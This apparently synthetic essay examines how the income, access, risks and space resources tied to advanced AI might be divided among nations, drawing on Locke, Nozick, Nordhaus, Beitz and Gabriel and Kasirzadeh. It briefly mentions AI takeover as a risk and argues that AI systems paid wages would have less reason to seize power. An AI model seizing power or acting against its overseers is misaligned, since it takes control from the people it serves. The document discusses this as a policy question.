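# How the benefits and burdens of advanced AI, and the resources of space, could be divided among nations

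## What is to be divided and who might claim it

Advanced AI is AI that can do a large share of economically valuable work, including research. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are building systems that come closer to this each year, and nearly everyone else will live with the results despite having no part in the work. Some results should be very good, such as new medicines and much higher output per person. Others are harms and risks, which may fall on people who gain little. How to divide these benefits and burdens among nations is a question for political philosophy and economics as much as for law. The question now extends to outer space because an economy run largely by machines could use far more energy and material than Earth can supply.

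Building advanced AI already takes investment on the scale of a major industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. Those who pay will expect a return. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) ask whether that expectation decides who should receive the benefits, or whether the benefits belong to some larger group, perhaps all of humanity.

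### Benefits and burdens

"The benefits of AI" can mean any of five goods, and a country can have one without the others.

The most obvious thing to divide is income. AI raises the income of workers and businesses that use it well. It also yields AI rents, the income that owners of models, chips, data centres and energy receive because these things are scarce. These rents accumulate in the countries where the owners are. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, China ranks second to the United States, yet its six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

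Access to models is a separate good. A nurse who consults a free model gains something even if the nurse's country owns no chips. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two older examples of how much access can depend on the choice of whoever holds a technology. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors took up the instrument only after a Flemish surgeon independently invented a similar one and published it in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent on the three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, so rival carmakers could copy it without paying. Volvo gave away access but did not share its income or give anyone a vote on the design of cars. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run,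 makes a similar choice. Unlike a seat belt, though, a model requires electricity and a network connection, and two billion people still have no internet.

A country needs much more to build AI than to get access to it. It needs compute (the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run), skilled people and reliable power. A country that has access but cannot build AI depends on a supplier who can raise the price or withdraw the service.

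Security is harder to share than any of these, because two countries can both grow richer but cannot each gain a military lead over the other. A weaker country can hope at most for some assurance that the stronger one will not use its lead.

The last good to be divided is a say in how companies and governments build and use AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that countries other than America and China have very little say. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives a reason to think this good could come to outweigh the others. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could quickly supply labour that makes up more than 99% of the economy. The board of the project that built it would decide whose instructions it follows, so the project might grow into something like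 a world government. This is conjecture, and it depends on AI research speeding itself up so fast that rivals cannot catch up. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a claim to material benefit and treat the right to a say separately. They think that right is probably real too, but that it needs its own argument.

Benefit sharing means deliberately extending AI's gains to other countries beyond what trade alone would do. It can take many forms, from a cash transfer to a seat on a board, and a government that asks for a board seat will not be satisfied with money instead.

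The burdens are divided differently. Job losses fall on people whose tasks a model can do, wherever they live; a call centre can lose its contracts to a model trained on another continent. Data centres' use of power and water mainly affects their neighbours, while their emissions affect everyone. *Research and Development* (2026), by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, about what New York state draws at its peak. It also reports that a year's use of a single model, GPT-4o, may take more water than 1.2 million people need for drinking.

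Of the benefits and burdens of advanced AI, the risks spread most widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list a takeover by AI itself, a takeover by the people who control it, and new weapons such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms. National borders would not stop any of these, so a country with no AI industry can bear its full share of the danger and receive hardly any of the income.

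### The possible claimants

Companies have the most familiar claim, because they put up the money and did the work, but a single model involves several companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The income from a model therefore goes partly to its developer, partly to the cloud provider, and partly to the firms that designed and made the chips.

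States can claim a share because they host or supply the industry, and any state can also claim one on behalf of its people. When states claim for their people, much depends on whether shares are set by country or by population. If a fund were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, the share per person in Tuvalu, which has about ten thousand inhabitants, would be more than a hundred thousand times the share per person in India. If the fund were split by population, Tuvalu would receive almost none of it.

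Individuals might instead hold the claim directly, with states acting at most as intermediaries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take this view, arguing that everyone has a claim, including people who contributed nothing to the invention, and that merely having the opportunity to benefit does not satisfy that claim. As context, they note that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day.

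A division made now may bind future people, who cannot bargain or vote on it. This could lead to lock-in, where a decision or distribution becomes practically impossible to reverse. Forethought's essay cites Thomas Jefferson, who believed that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years. The essay similarly recommends that new institutions governing AI and space expire unless a later generation, or the same one with more knowledge, votes to renew them. This protects future people without deciding how much they are owed, and perhaps no more can be done for them while their number and wants are unknown.

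AI systems are the most unusual potential claimants. Forethought considers giving them welfare rights and a right of self-ownership, under which people would have to pay them for their labour. The moral case depends on whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and nobody knows whether they do. The prudential case is that an AI with something of its own has less reason to seize power. Paying AI systems would put them in competition with every claimant already named, because their owners could not keep or give away the money paid as wages.

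### Who owns the models and the chips

The United States and China lead in the number of notable AI models. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 59 in 2025 and China with 35. An earlier Stanford HAI tally (2026) had 50 and 30, with South Korea next at 5, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the order is the same. In quality, Stanford HAI put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026.

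Compute is far more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise the 5% to perhaps 7 or 8%, still less than a third of Google's share.

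These figures are for ownership, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that an American firm may well own a data centre in another country. The split by location is slightly different. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and some 18% elsewhere. Five American-owned developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, by the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. That is more than a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, but the margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure alone could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

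Ordinary data centres, which also hold websites and company records, are spread more widely. The United States has 43% of their capacity and the top five countries have 69%, according to industry figures in Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. These figures do not measure AI capacity. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, finds that only 32 countries host data centres fit for advanced AI development, while more than 150 have none.

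A few countries without leading AI models have something that the leaders need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Forethought's essay names the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as homes of other essential parts of the supply chain. Chips and the machines that make them are slow to produce, so in the early stages of a rapid advance in AI, these countries would have real bargaining power that most others lack.

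### Why AI brings space into the question

Industry links AI to space. Today a new factory needs workers and engineers, and populations grow slowly. If AI could do the design and management, and robots the digging and assembly, factories could make the machines for more factories, and industry could double repeatedly without more human workers. Energy, raw materials and places to shed waste heat would then limit its growth.

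MacAskill and Moorhouse base this prospect on the growth of research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI's total rivals that of humans, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. The step from faster research to industrial growth seems the weaker part of the argument, because mines and power stations take years to build, and no existing factory makes all of its own parts, let alone its own power supply. But some arithmetic shows that the argument holds even if growth is slow, as long as the doublings continue.

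The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with the planet's radius, R, at its distance from the Sun, d. The fraction caught is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6,371 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts. Thirteen doublings would raise that to all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another 31 would raise it to the Sun's whole output. If energy use doubled every year, an illustration rather than a forecast, it would reach the first level in 13 years and the second in 44. At one doubling every ten years, reaching the second would take more than four centuries. Either way, most of the growth would happen off the planet. If the Sun's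 output were divided equally among everyone now alive, each person's share would equal more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Forethought's essay argues that a country or company that reached these resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting, and so turn a brief technological lead into a permanent one. No law clearly prevents this, since it is unsettled which private uses of space resources the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. The essay also argues that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie among the stars, and that an early allocation of them could last for a very long time. It concedes that the officials and companies concerned do not discuss such things seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. They may be right about the timing, but the size of the stakes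 does not depend on it.

By a rough estimate, 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even a signal sent today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. The observable universe extends to about 46.5 billion light years. Cubing the ratio of these distances gives the reachable share of its volume, about 4.5%. If the observable universe holds 400 billion galaxies, about 18 billion are therefore reachable. Counts that include very small and faint galaxies are several times higher, while real ships would travel slower than light and reach fewer. Even so, a single large galaxy contains a hundred billion stars or more, so the solar system is a tiny fraction of what could be divided.

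Four views compete over how to divide these benefits, burdens and resources. One is that those who build the technology, or who arrive first at an unowned resource, may keep what they gain. Another is that everyone on Earth has a claim to the benefits. A third treats sharing as part of a bargain for safety and peace. Under the fourth, countries would hold AI capacity of their own so that they don't depend on others' generosity. Supporters of these views disagree about what is fair and also about matters of fact: whether advanced AI will widen the gap between countries, who will bear its burdens, whether a promise to share can bind the company or government that makes it, and how earlier sharing schemes turned out. Space raises the further questions of what the law allows and how anyone could allocate the resources of the solar system or of the galaxies beyond it.

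## The case that builders and first arrivals may keep their gains

In most of economic life, people keep what they make or what they find unowned, and few are asked to justify it. Defenders of the same rule for AI and space make three arguments, and a person can accept any of them and reject the others. The first is that builders and first arrivals have a right to their gains. The second is that nobody would finance the work without the prospect of keeping those gains. The third is that builders end up with little of the value anyway, because most of it reaches users through lower prices.

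### Ownership through labour

The argument from right goes back to Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke believes that God gave the Earth to mankind in common, but argues that individuals can still acquire private property because each person owns their own body, and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns in a wood has joined labour to them, so the acorns belong to the gatherer, provided that there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Locke adds that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils. They need nobody's consent, because people who had to wait for all mankind to agree would starve. The same rule covers fish from the ocean and ore from common ground. It also gives a master the turf that a servant cuts, so Locke would probably have credited the owner of a mining robot with the robot's work.

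Locke also thought that labour creates at least nine-tenths of the value of the things people use. He argued that an enclosed acre yields ten times as much as a wild one, so a farmer who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred in effect gives ninety acres to everyone else. AI seems to fit this reasoning better than farming, since the raw silicon in a chip costs very little. But a model also depends on text that millions of other people wrote, which is the basis of a rival claim.

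The best-known modern version is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick doubted that mixing labour with a thing could settle who owns it. He asked whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars owns the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea gains the sea or loses the juice. He also asked why, if labour matters because it adds value, the worker should own more than the added value. He left these puzzles open and relied on a weak form of the proviso, under which taking an unowned thing is legitimate if it leaves nobody worse off than when everyone was free to use it. Losing the chance to become an owner does not count as being worse off, nor does losing business to a competitor. An owner who makes others worse off can put this right by compensating them. Whatever people then acquire by gift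 or voluntary exchange is theirs, however unequal the result.

On this view, a company that bought its chips, paid its engineers and trained a model owes nobody a share of the income. Even Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who defend a universal claim to benefit, accept that voluntary effort and skill may create an entitlement. They call the universal claim *pro tanto*, meaning it always has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it.

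### The need to reward investment

Someone who does not believe in natural property rights may still want builders to keep their gains so that they go on building. In an example from *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a company called Parent creates Orphan, a company run by an autonomous AI, and the two dispute who owns some trade secrets. Both could use the secrets equally well, so efficient use does not favor either one. But if Parent had expected to lose the secrets, it would have invested less in developing Orphan, and the paper concludes that the harm from this reduced investment would outweigh any gain from dividing the property.

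AI investors need an unusually high return because their assets go out of date so fast. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that a chip loses value when a better one appears, even if it still works perfectly. If bonds pay 5% a year and chips lose 30% of their value each year, the chips must earn 35% of their price in the first year just to match bonds. Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production needs them, because less investment would leave them with less equipment and lower wages. Investment depends on current revenue as well as expected returns. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the race between open and closed models as mainly a question of economics, in which income from customers pays for the next round of investment.

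Space mining has the same problem, with a longer wait. A company would have to find a suitable asteroid, reach it and build equipment that works there before it sold anything. It would be unlikely to do this if a rival could land nearby and take the ore. First possession, the rule that whoever first takes an unowned thing becomes its owner, gives people a reason to search. It also prevents disputes over what they find, as long as they announce their claim clearly.

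The incentive argument justifies only as much reward as it takes to get the work done. If investors would have financed a model for a tenfold return, letting them keep a hundredfold return was unnecessary. Defenders can answer that investors in risky projects depend on the rare enormous success. A project with a 1% chance of returning 200 times the investment has an expected return of twice the investment. If a government takes half of that payoff, the expected return only equals the investment, and investors have little reason to put money in. This is a good answer for AI companies and perhaps for asteroid mines, but it has almost no force for distant galaxies. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the low end of what Albrecht thinks savers require, $7 trillion a thousand years from now is worth about one dollar today, so the prospect of owning a galaxy adds almost nothing to the incentive to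 invest in a data centre.

### How much innovators keep

Economists call the extra profit that a firm makes by capturing part of the returns to innovation a Schumpeterian profit, after Joseph Schumpeter. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated these profits for American businesses outside farming and concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of what society gains. A 2004 version of the study, which used data for 1948 to 2001, put the share at about 2.2%. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and prices. Higher productivity led mainly to lower prices, rather than to the higher profits that would be expected if innovators kept most of the value they created. In the same way, an alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would soon see the price of gold fall.

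Two estimates lie behind the 2.2%. Innovators captured about 7% of the value of an innovation at first, and their share then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. To see how these combine, suppose that an innovation saves society an amount S every year from now on. With a discount rate of r, the savings are worth S / r today, and the innovator's part is worth 0.07S / (r + 0.20). The innovator's share of the total is therefore:

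0.07r / (r + 0.20)

At a discount rate of 9%, this comes to 2.2%. At 5% it is 1.4%, because a lower rate gives more weight to later years, when the innovator's share has shrunk.

AI prices have fallen much faster than most prices. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years. Prices fall faster for a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and its estimates for other tests and ability levels range from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls came near the end of the period and may not last. At the top of the market, Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and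 Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut its price for a million tokens of output from $50 to $40 in November while releasing better models.

Competition from open-weight models is one reason to expect prices to keep falling, because any cloud provider can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) notes that Kimi's price of $10 per million output tokens is half that of Claude Opus 5.5, which Kimi roughly equals on its maker's own tests.

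If an innovator's share shrinks by 20% a year, it takes about three years to halve. An AI developer whose rivals catch up in three to six months should lose its advantage much sooner, so its share from selling models alone could be even smaller than Nordhaus's 2.2%. There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

The best model at any moment can still be very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives $26.54 per test task at maximum effort, while its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives $2.11, though the figures may come from different versions of the test. If the best model is worth far more than the second best, as it might be in a military contest or in AI research, a three-month lead could be enough. Raschka also warns that companies may have had better private models for some time.

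Nordhaus's figure also leaves out the ordinary return on capital. Between 1948 and 2001, workers usually received well over half of American income, so low profits from innovation meant that most people gained. If machines did most of the work, the owners of chips, power stations and land could receive most of the income even if innovators earned no extra profit. This seems to be the most serious difficulty in applying the estimate to advanced AI, and it affects whether wealth will become more concentrated.

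Finally, the estimate covers American producers but not where their customers live. Low prices do little for someone who has no internet connection or whose wages fall faster than prices. The diffusion argument is therefore good evidence that model developers will not keep most of what they create, provided they sell it and have close rivals, but it is weak evidence about how much will reach poor countries.

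### A state's duty to its own citizens

Governments can argue that they should keep the gains because a state owes its first duty to its citizens, who pay its taxes, obey its laws and rely on it for defence. It may therefore try to keep the income and military advantages of AI at home, much as parents may spend money on their own children while other children have less.

American policy since 2025 follows this reasoning. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, and another order set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models and applications to sell abroad and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. The programme's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and make other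 countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for these sales case by case. At a summit in India the following month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and promoted American technology as the alternative.

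Exports spread access to AI, and a country that buys an American package may gain a great deal. But most of the income and most of the ability to build AI stay in the United States.

Every state has a real duty to its own citizens. Kenya's government owes Kenyans the same effort that the American government owes Americans. This duty gives each government a reason to bargain hard, but it does not settle what they should agree on. It also does not entitle a state to things it had no right to, just as parents may feed their own children first but may not take the neighbours' food. The appeal to security is harder to answer, because a government that handed a military lead to a hostile rival would fail at its most basic task. But security is a reason to withhold only technology that a rival could use to do harm, and it does not justify keeping the profits from a new cancer drug.

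The national argument also conflicts with the argument from entitlement. If Nvidia owns its chips outright, a government that forbids their sale, or takes a quarter of the proceeds, interferes with Nvidia's property. Someone who defends both arguments has to explain why the state may claim part of a company's gains for Americans while nobody may claim any for the rest of the world.

### Enough and as good for others

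Whether entitlement extends to everything that advanced AI could bring depends on the proviso, and the answer varies with what someone takes.

A software model easily passes this test, because training it leaves other people free to read the same published text, hire engineers and train their own. Nozick gives the similar example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and deprives nobody by selling it only on the researcher's own terms. The answer changes if the owner also wants to stop others from making the same thing. Nozick thought that independent inventors should be free to use what they invent, and that patents should last only about as long as others would have needed to make the invention themselves. Since open models are three months behind, an exclusive right to a given level of AI would last for months by this standard, or somewhat longer if open developers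 have been learning from the closed models' output. A company can keep its model secret without such a right, but a government that withholds chips to prevent other countries from building AI needs one, and Nozick's theory doesn't provide it.

A single asteroid is a closer case. *Owning asteroids* (2026) applies Locke's theory to one, arguing that miners turn a rock drifting in space into a productive mine. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids, so there would be enough left for others. It is less certain that the rest would be as good, because few asteroids are both rich in metal and easy to reach. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Property in space*, which traces American law on space resources to Locke, suggests that one asteroid 1,600 feet wide might yield more platinum than people have ever mined on Earth. That much platinum could ruin existing mines, but on Nozick's version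 this would be ordinary competition, which doesn't count against the miners' claim.

Locke makes an exception, which fits space well, for land that people have agreed by law to keep in common. No one may enclose any of it without the others' consent, but someone with a right to dig there owns the ore they dig up. If the Outer Space Treaty is such an agreement, a company could own the platinum it mines from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. Some doubt that Locke is a useful guide to space. One view in the exchange between Lowe and Milligan in *Who owns the moon* is that the solar system differs so much from Earth that it needs a new type of economy.

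Nozick's theory addresses Forethought's worry about a permanent lead won in space, because it treats taking every asteroid differently from taking one. Under the theory, no one may build up a total holding, even through fair purchases, that they would not have been allowed to take all at once. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if the others dried up by accident. Nozick believed that free markets would almost never produce such a case, but he made an exception for organisations that use force. A company or state whose AI gave it military superiority might well be such an organisation.

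Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, defends first possession without relying on how much is left for others. He argues that first arrivals begin the work of creating wealth and that latecomers get most of the benefit. The settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 took land that nobody can now take, yet the poorest Americans today live decades longer than the settlers did. The land already had inhabitants, and Schmidtz condemns taking it from them, but asteroids do not raise that problem. Leaving things unowned can also destroy them. Fishers in the Philippines and Tonga have poured bleach onto coral reefs to catch fish, because any fish they left would have gone to someone else. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso requires somebody to take control of it. But a village or a public agency could do that, so the argument supports having an owner more than it supports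 the first arrival.

Kogelmann and Ogden (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, reach a similar result with a formal model. They compare a lax proviso with one that lets each person take only an equal share. Under the lax rule, land comes into use earlier, its owners invest in it, and goods become cheaper relative to wages. Eventually everyone is better off, including those who got no land. The argument is weaker for advanced AI because it depends on people earning wages. If machines did nearly all the work, people without property might have no wages to buy the cheaper goods with.

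Some libertarians reject the proviso altogether. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, disputes one of their arguments, that anyone may take an unowned thing without conditions. The argument does seem weak, because the taker needs no owner's permission, but it does not follow that the taker may forbid everyone else to use the thing.

The two versions of the proviso differ most over claims to galaxies. On Nozick's version, a company that claims the Andromeda galaxy harms nobody, since people only look at it. The stricter version, which requires leaving everyone an equal chance to take as much, also allows a claim to one galaxy, because about 20 billion are within reach, more than two for each person alive. But whoever first sends out self-copying machines might violate the stricter version by taking nearly all the galaxies, since nobody who set out later could overtake machines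 that travel close to the speed of light. Trade benefited latecomers in America, but it would not help latecomers here, because even a message from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to arrive.

Locke and Nozick both limit what first arrivals may keep. For Locke, land that its owner leaves to waste is open to anyone, so landing one probe would not secure ownership of a hundred billion stars. Nozick discusses someone who finds the whole supply of a medicine in a remote place. The finder may keep it at first, but the right might have to lapse, for example at death, because others would eventually have found the medicine too. The same reasoning might limit claims to galaxies, since other people would probably reach them within centuries of the first expedition, a very short time compared with how long the first owners might hold them.

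The last defence is that inequality on this scale need not matter. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy, and would gladly accept a long life with a thousand times today's wealth while others owned galaxies. Zvi grants that the best counterargument is that great wealth turns into power, but doubts that anyone would respect property on that scale for long. *On owning galaxies* likewise calls it naive to expect that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. If these doubts are right, legal title would protect the owners of galaxies no better than it would protect everyone else.

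## The case that everyone on Earth has a claim to the benefits

The main alternative to letting builders keep their gains is the view that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his common good principle, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought this was compatible with profit, since a company could keep its ordinary earnings and share only what exceeded some enormous threshold. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, later developed the idea. A summary of their proposals, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, gives two reasons for universal benefit: people exposed to a risk deserve part of any reward, and generosity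 costs little to someone with a vast fortune.

The common good principle gives developers a goal, but it does not explain why a fisher in Madagascar who has never used a computer has a claim on a company in California. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in July 2026. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that are transformational and beneficial. This rules out only the idea that those who build them may keep all the benefit.

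Their contrast between the hidden forceps and the open seat-belt patent shows how much can depend on whether an invention is shared. Doctors adopted forceps within a decade of the design's publication, so secrecy probably accounts for most of the century-long delay in their use. Volvo's seat belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. But both devices were cheap to develop and easy to copy, unlike a leading AI model, so the contrast doesn't settle what AI developers owe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments on that question.

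### Need and beneficence

The argument from human rights holds that everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, shelter, health care and education. When people lack them, others who can help have a duty to do so. Sometimes a technology is the only or best way to supply these essentials, as a drug may be in an epidemic. People who need it then have a claim to it, which can override the owner's right to exclusive control. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) supports this reasoning because it gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, though it also protects the material interests of authors.

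Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most uses of AI aren't yet necessary for anyone's rights, but they expect this could change. They also think it is enough for a technology to be the best feasible means of securing those rights. Mobile phones, for example, have helped people in poor countries earn a living and get health information without the conditions that governments attach to foreign aid.

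It is also unclear why a company should have the duty. On one account of human rights, the duty falls first on a person's own government and passes to whoever can help if that government fails. On another, everyone has the duty directly but may choose how to fulfil it. Either way, a company with a useful model could end up doing more than its fair share because others did less, a result that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept.

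The argument is strongest for the poorest people, and it no longer applies once basic needs are met. If everyone in Portugal has enough food, schooling and medical care, the argument gives the Portuguese no further claim, however rich AI makes Americans. The threshold can rise, though, because what counts as a decent life depends on the technology of the time. If AI made most cancers easy to cure, a cure might become part of the right to health.

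The argument from beneficence has no such limit. In its strict form it relies on act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do whatever has the best overall results. Many philosophers find this theory too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer the weaker premise that people ought to do something extraordinarily good when they can do it with little sacrifice. On this premise, developers ought to share the benefits of advanced AI, because they would do enormous good while giving up little.

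The obvious difficulty is that AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, while the philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute size of a sacrifice matters too. Once a model is built, letting one more person use it usually costs very little. But if investors expect to give away too much, they may not pay for the next model.

A duty to give also does not always entitle anyone to receive. A rich person may have a duty to give to charity although no particular poor person has a right to the money. Beneficence is therefore a clearer argument that developers ought to share the benefits of AI than that everyone has a claim against those developers.

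### Luck, knowledge and the world economy

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair that some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. If fortunate people have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness, sharing AI is one way to do so, because access to technology strongly affects a country's growth.

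This argument does not depend on who caused the inequality, and it applies even after everyone has escaped poverty. Its weak point is the step from unfairness to responsibility. Some philosophers believe that people owe redress only for wrongs they have done, or only to those with whom they share institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life. This is true, but it will not persuade someone who rejects the step.

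The argument from bad luck is also presented as applying to everyone, which seems too generous. A child born into a comfortable family in Zurich has had good luck, so the argument gives that child no claim. Fairness alone also doesn't favour spreading the benefits of AI over destroying them, since either would make people more equal, so the reason for spreading them has to come from beneficence.

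The fourth argument is that AI builds on ideas and methods that people around the world have developed over thousands of years. Modern computing, for example, depends on the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Scientists who draw on this shared knowledge are expected to add to it, so AI developers should give something back. Many people also contribute to AI today, including miners, teachers and the taxpayers who fund research, and anyone who contributes to a joint product deserves a fair return.

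Nozick denied that people must pay for benefits they did not ask for. He imagined neighbours taking turns to broadcast entertainment over a public-address system, and argued that enjoying it from a window does not oblige someone to give up a day to run it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers differ from this listener because they deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how much developers owe. A company could say that it already gives back through wages, taxes, published research and useful products. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create supports this argument, although the people who gain from lower prices are not always those who contributed the knowledge.

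The argument from knowledge supports claims only for people who contributed, and infants and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument may not cover everyone unless all people also own some natural resources in common. They answer that, because nobody can trace every contribution, the best approach in practice is to make sure that everyone benefits. This is a sensible rule for making payments, but it doesn't show that each recipient has earned one. If contributing earns people a return, those who contributed more should also receive more.

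The last of the five arguments concerns global economic justice. Many philosophers think that principles of justice apply to institutions that involve cooperation, coerce people and shape their lives without their consent. In the world economy, people cooperate through trade, governments enforce the rules with sanctions, and almost nobody can opt out. Its rules should therefore be fair to everyone, but some 650 million people go hungry, and trade rules often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poor ones. Those who gain from unjust arrangements, or who have the power to correct them, should help to do so, and AI developers fit both descriptions.

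This argument gives nearly everyone a claim, because nearly everyone takes part in the world economy. If sharing AI's benefits is a remedy for unfair rules, the claim ends when the rules become fair, but it continues if fair rules themselves require wealth to be widely distributed.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a world like today's almost everyone is owed something significant, but they do not say how much. They accept many ways of providing it, including ordinary sales where prices don't keep people out, though they doubt that markets will be enough because many countries lack the necessary infrastructure. A company whose free chatbot reaches a billion people might say that it has already done its part, and without a stated amount it is hard to tell when a company has met its obligation.

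### Resources that nobody made

Engineers make AI models, but nobody made the copper in a data centre or the metal in an asteroid. A claim to share natural resources can therefore succeed even if every argument for sharing the benefits of inventions fails.

The best-known version builds on the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class or talents. One principle he derived, the difference principle, allows economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls applied it only within a single society. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz asked what representatives of different countries would choose if they did not know what resources their own country had.

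Beitz argues that nobody deserves to live on top of a gold mine. Nobody deserves their talents either, but talents are part of who a person is, whereas minerals belong to nobody until someone takes them. Because resources are scarce, those who take them leave others with less. The representatives would therefore protect themselves by agreeing to a resource redistribution principle, which would give each society a fair chance to develop just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. This principle rests on the broader idea that each person has an equal initial claim to a share of all available resources, and that departures from equality must benefit the least advantaged. Beitz's argument would hold even if countries never traded.

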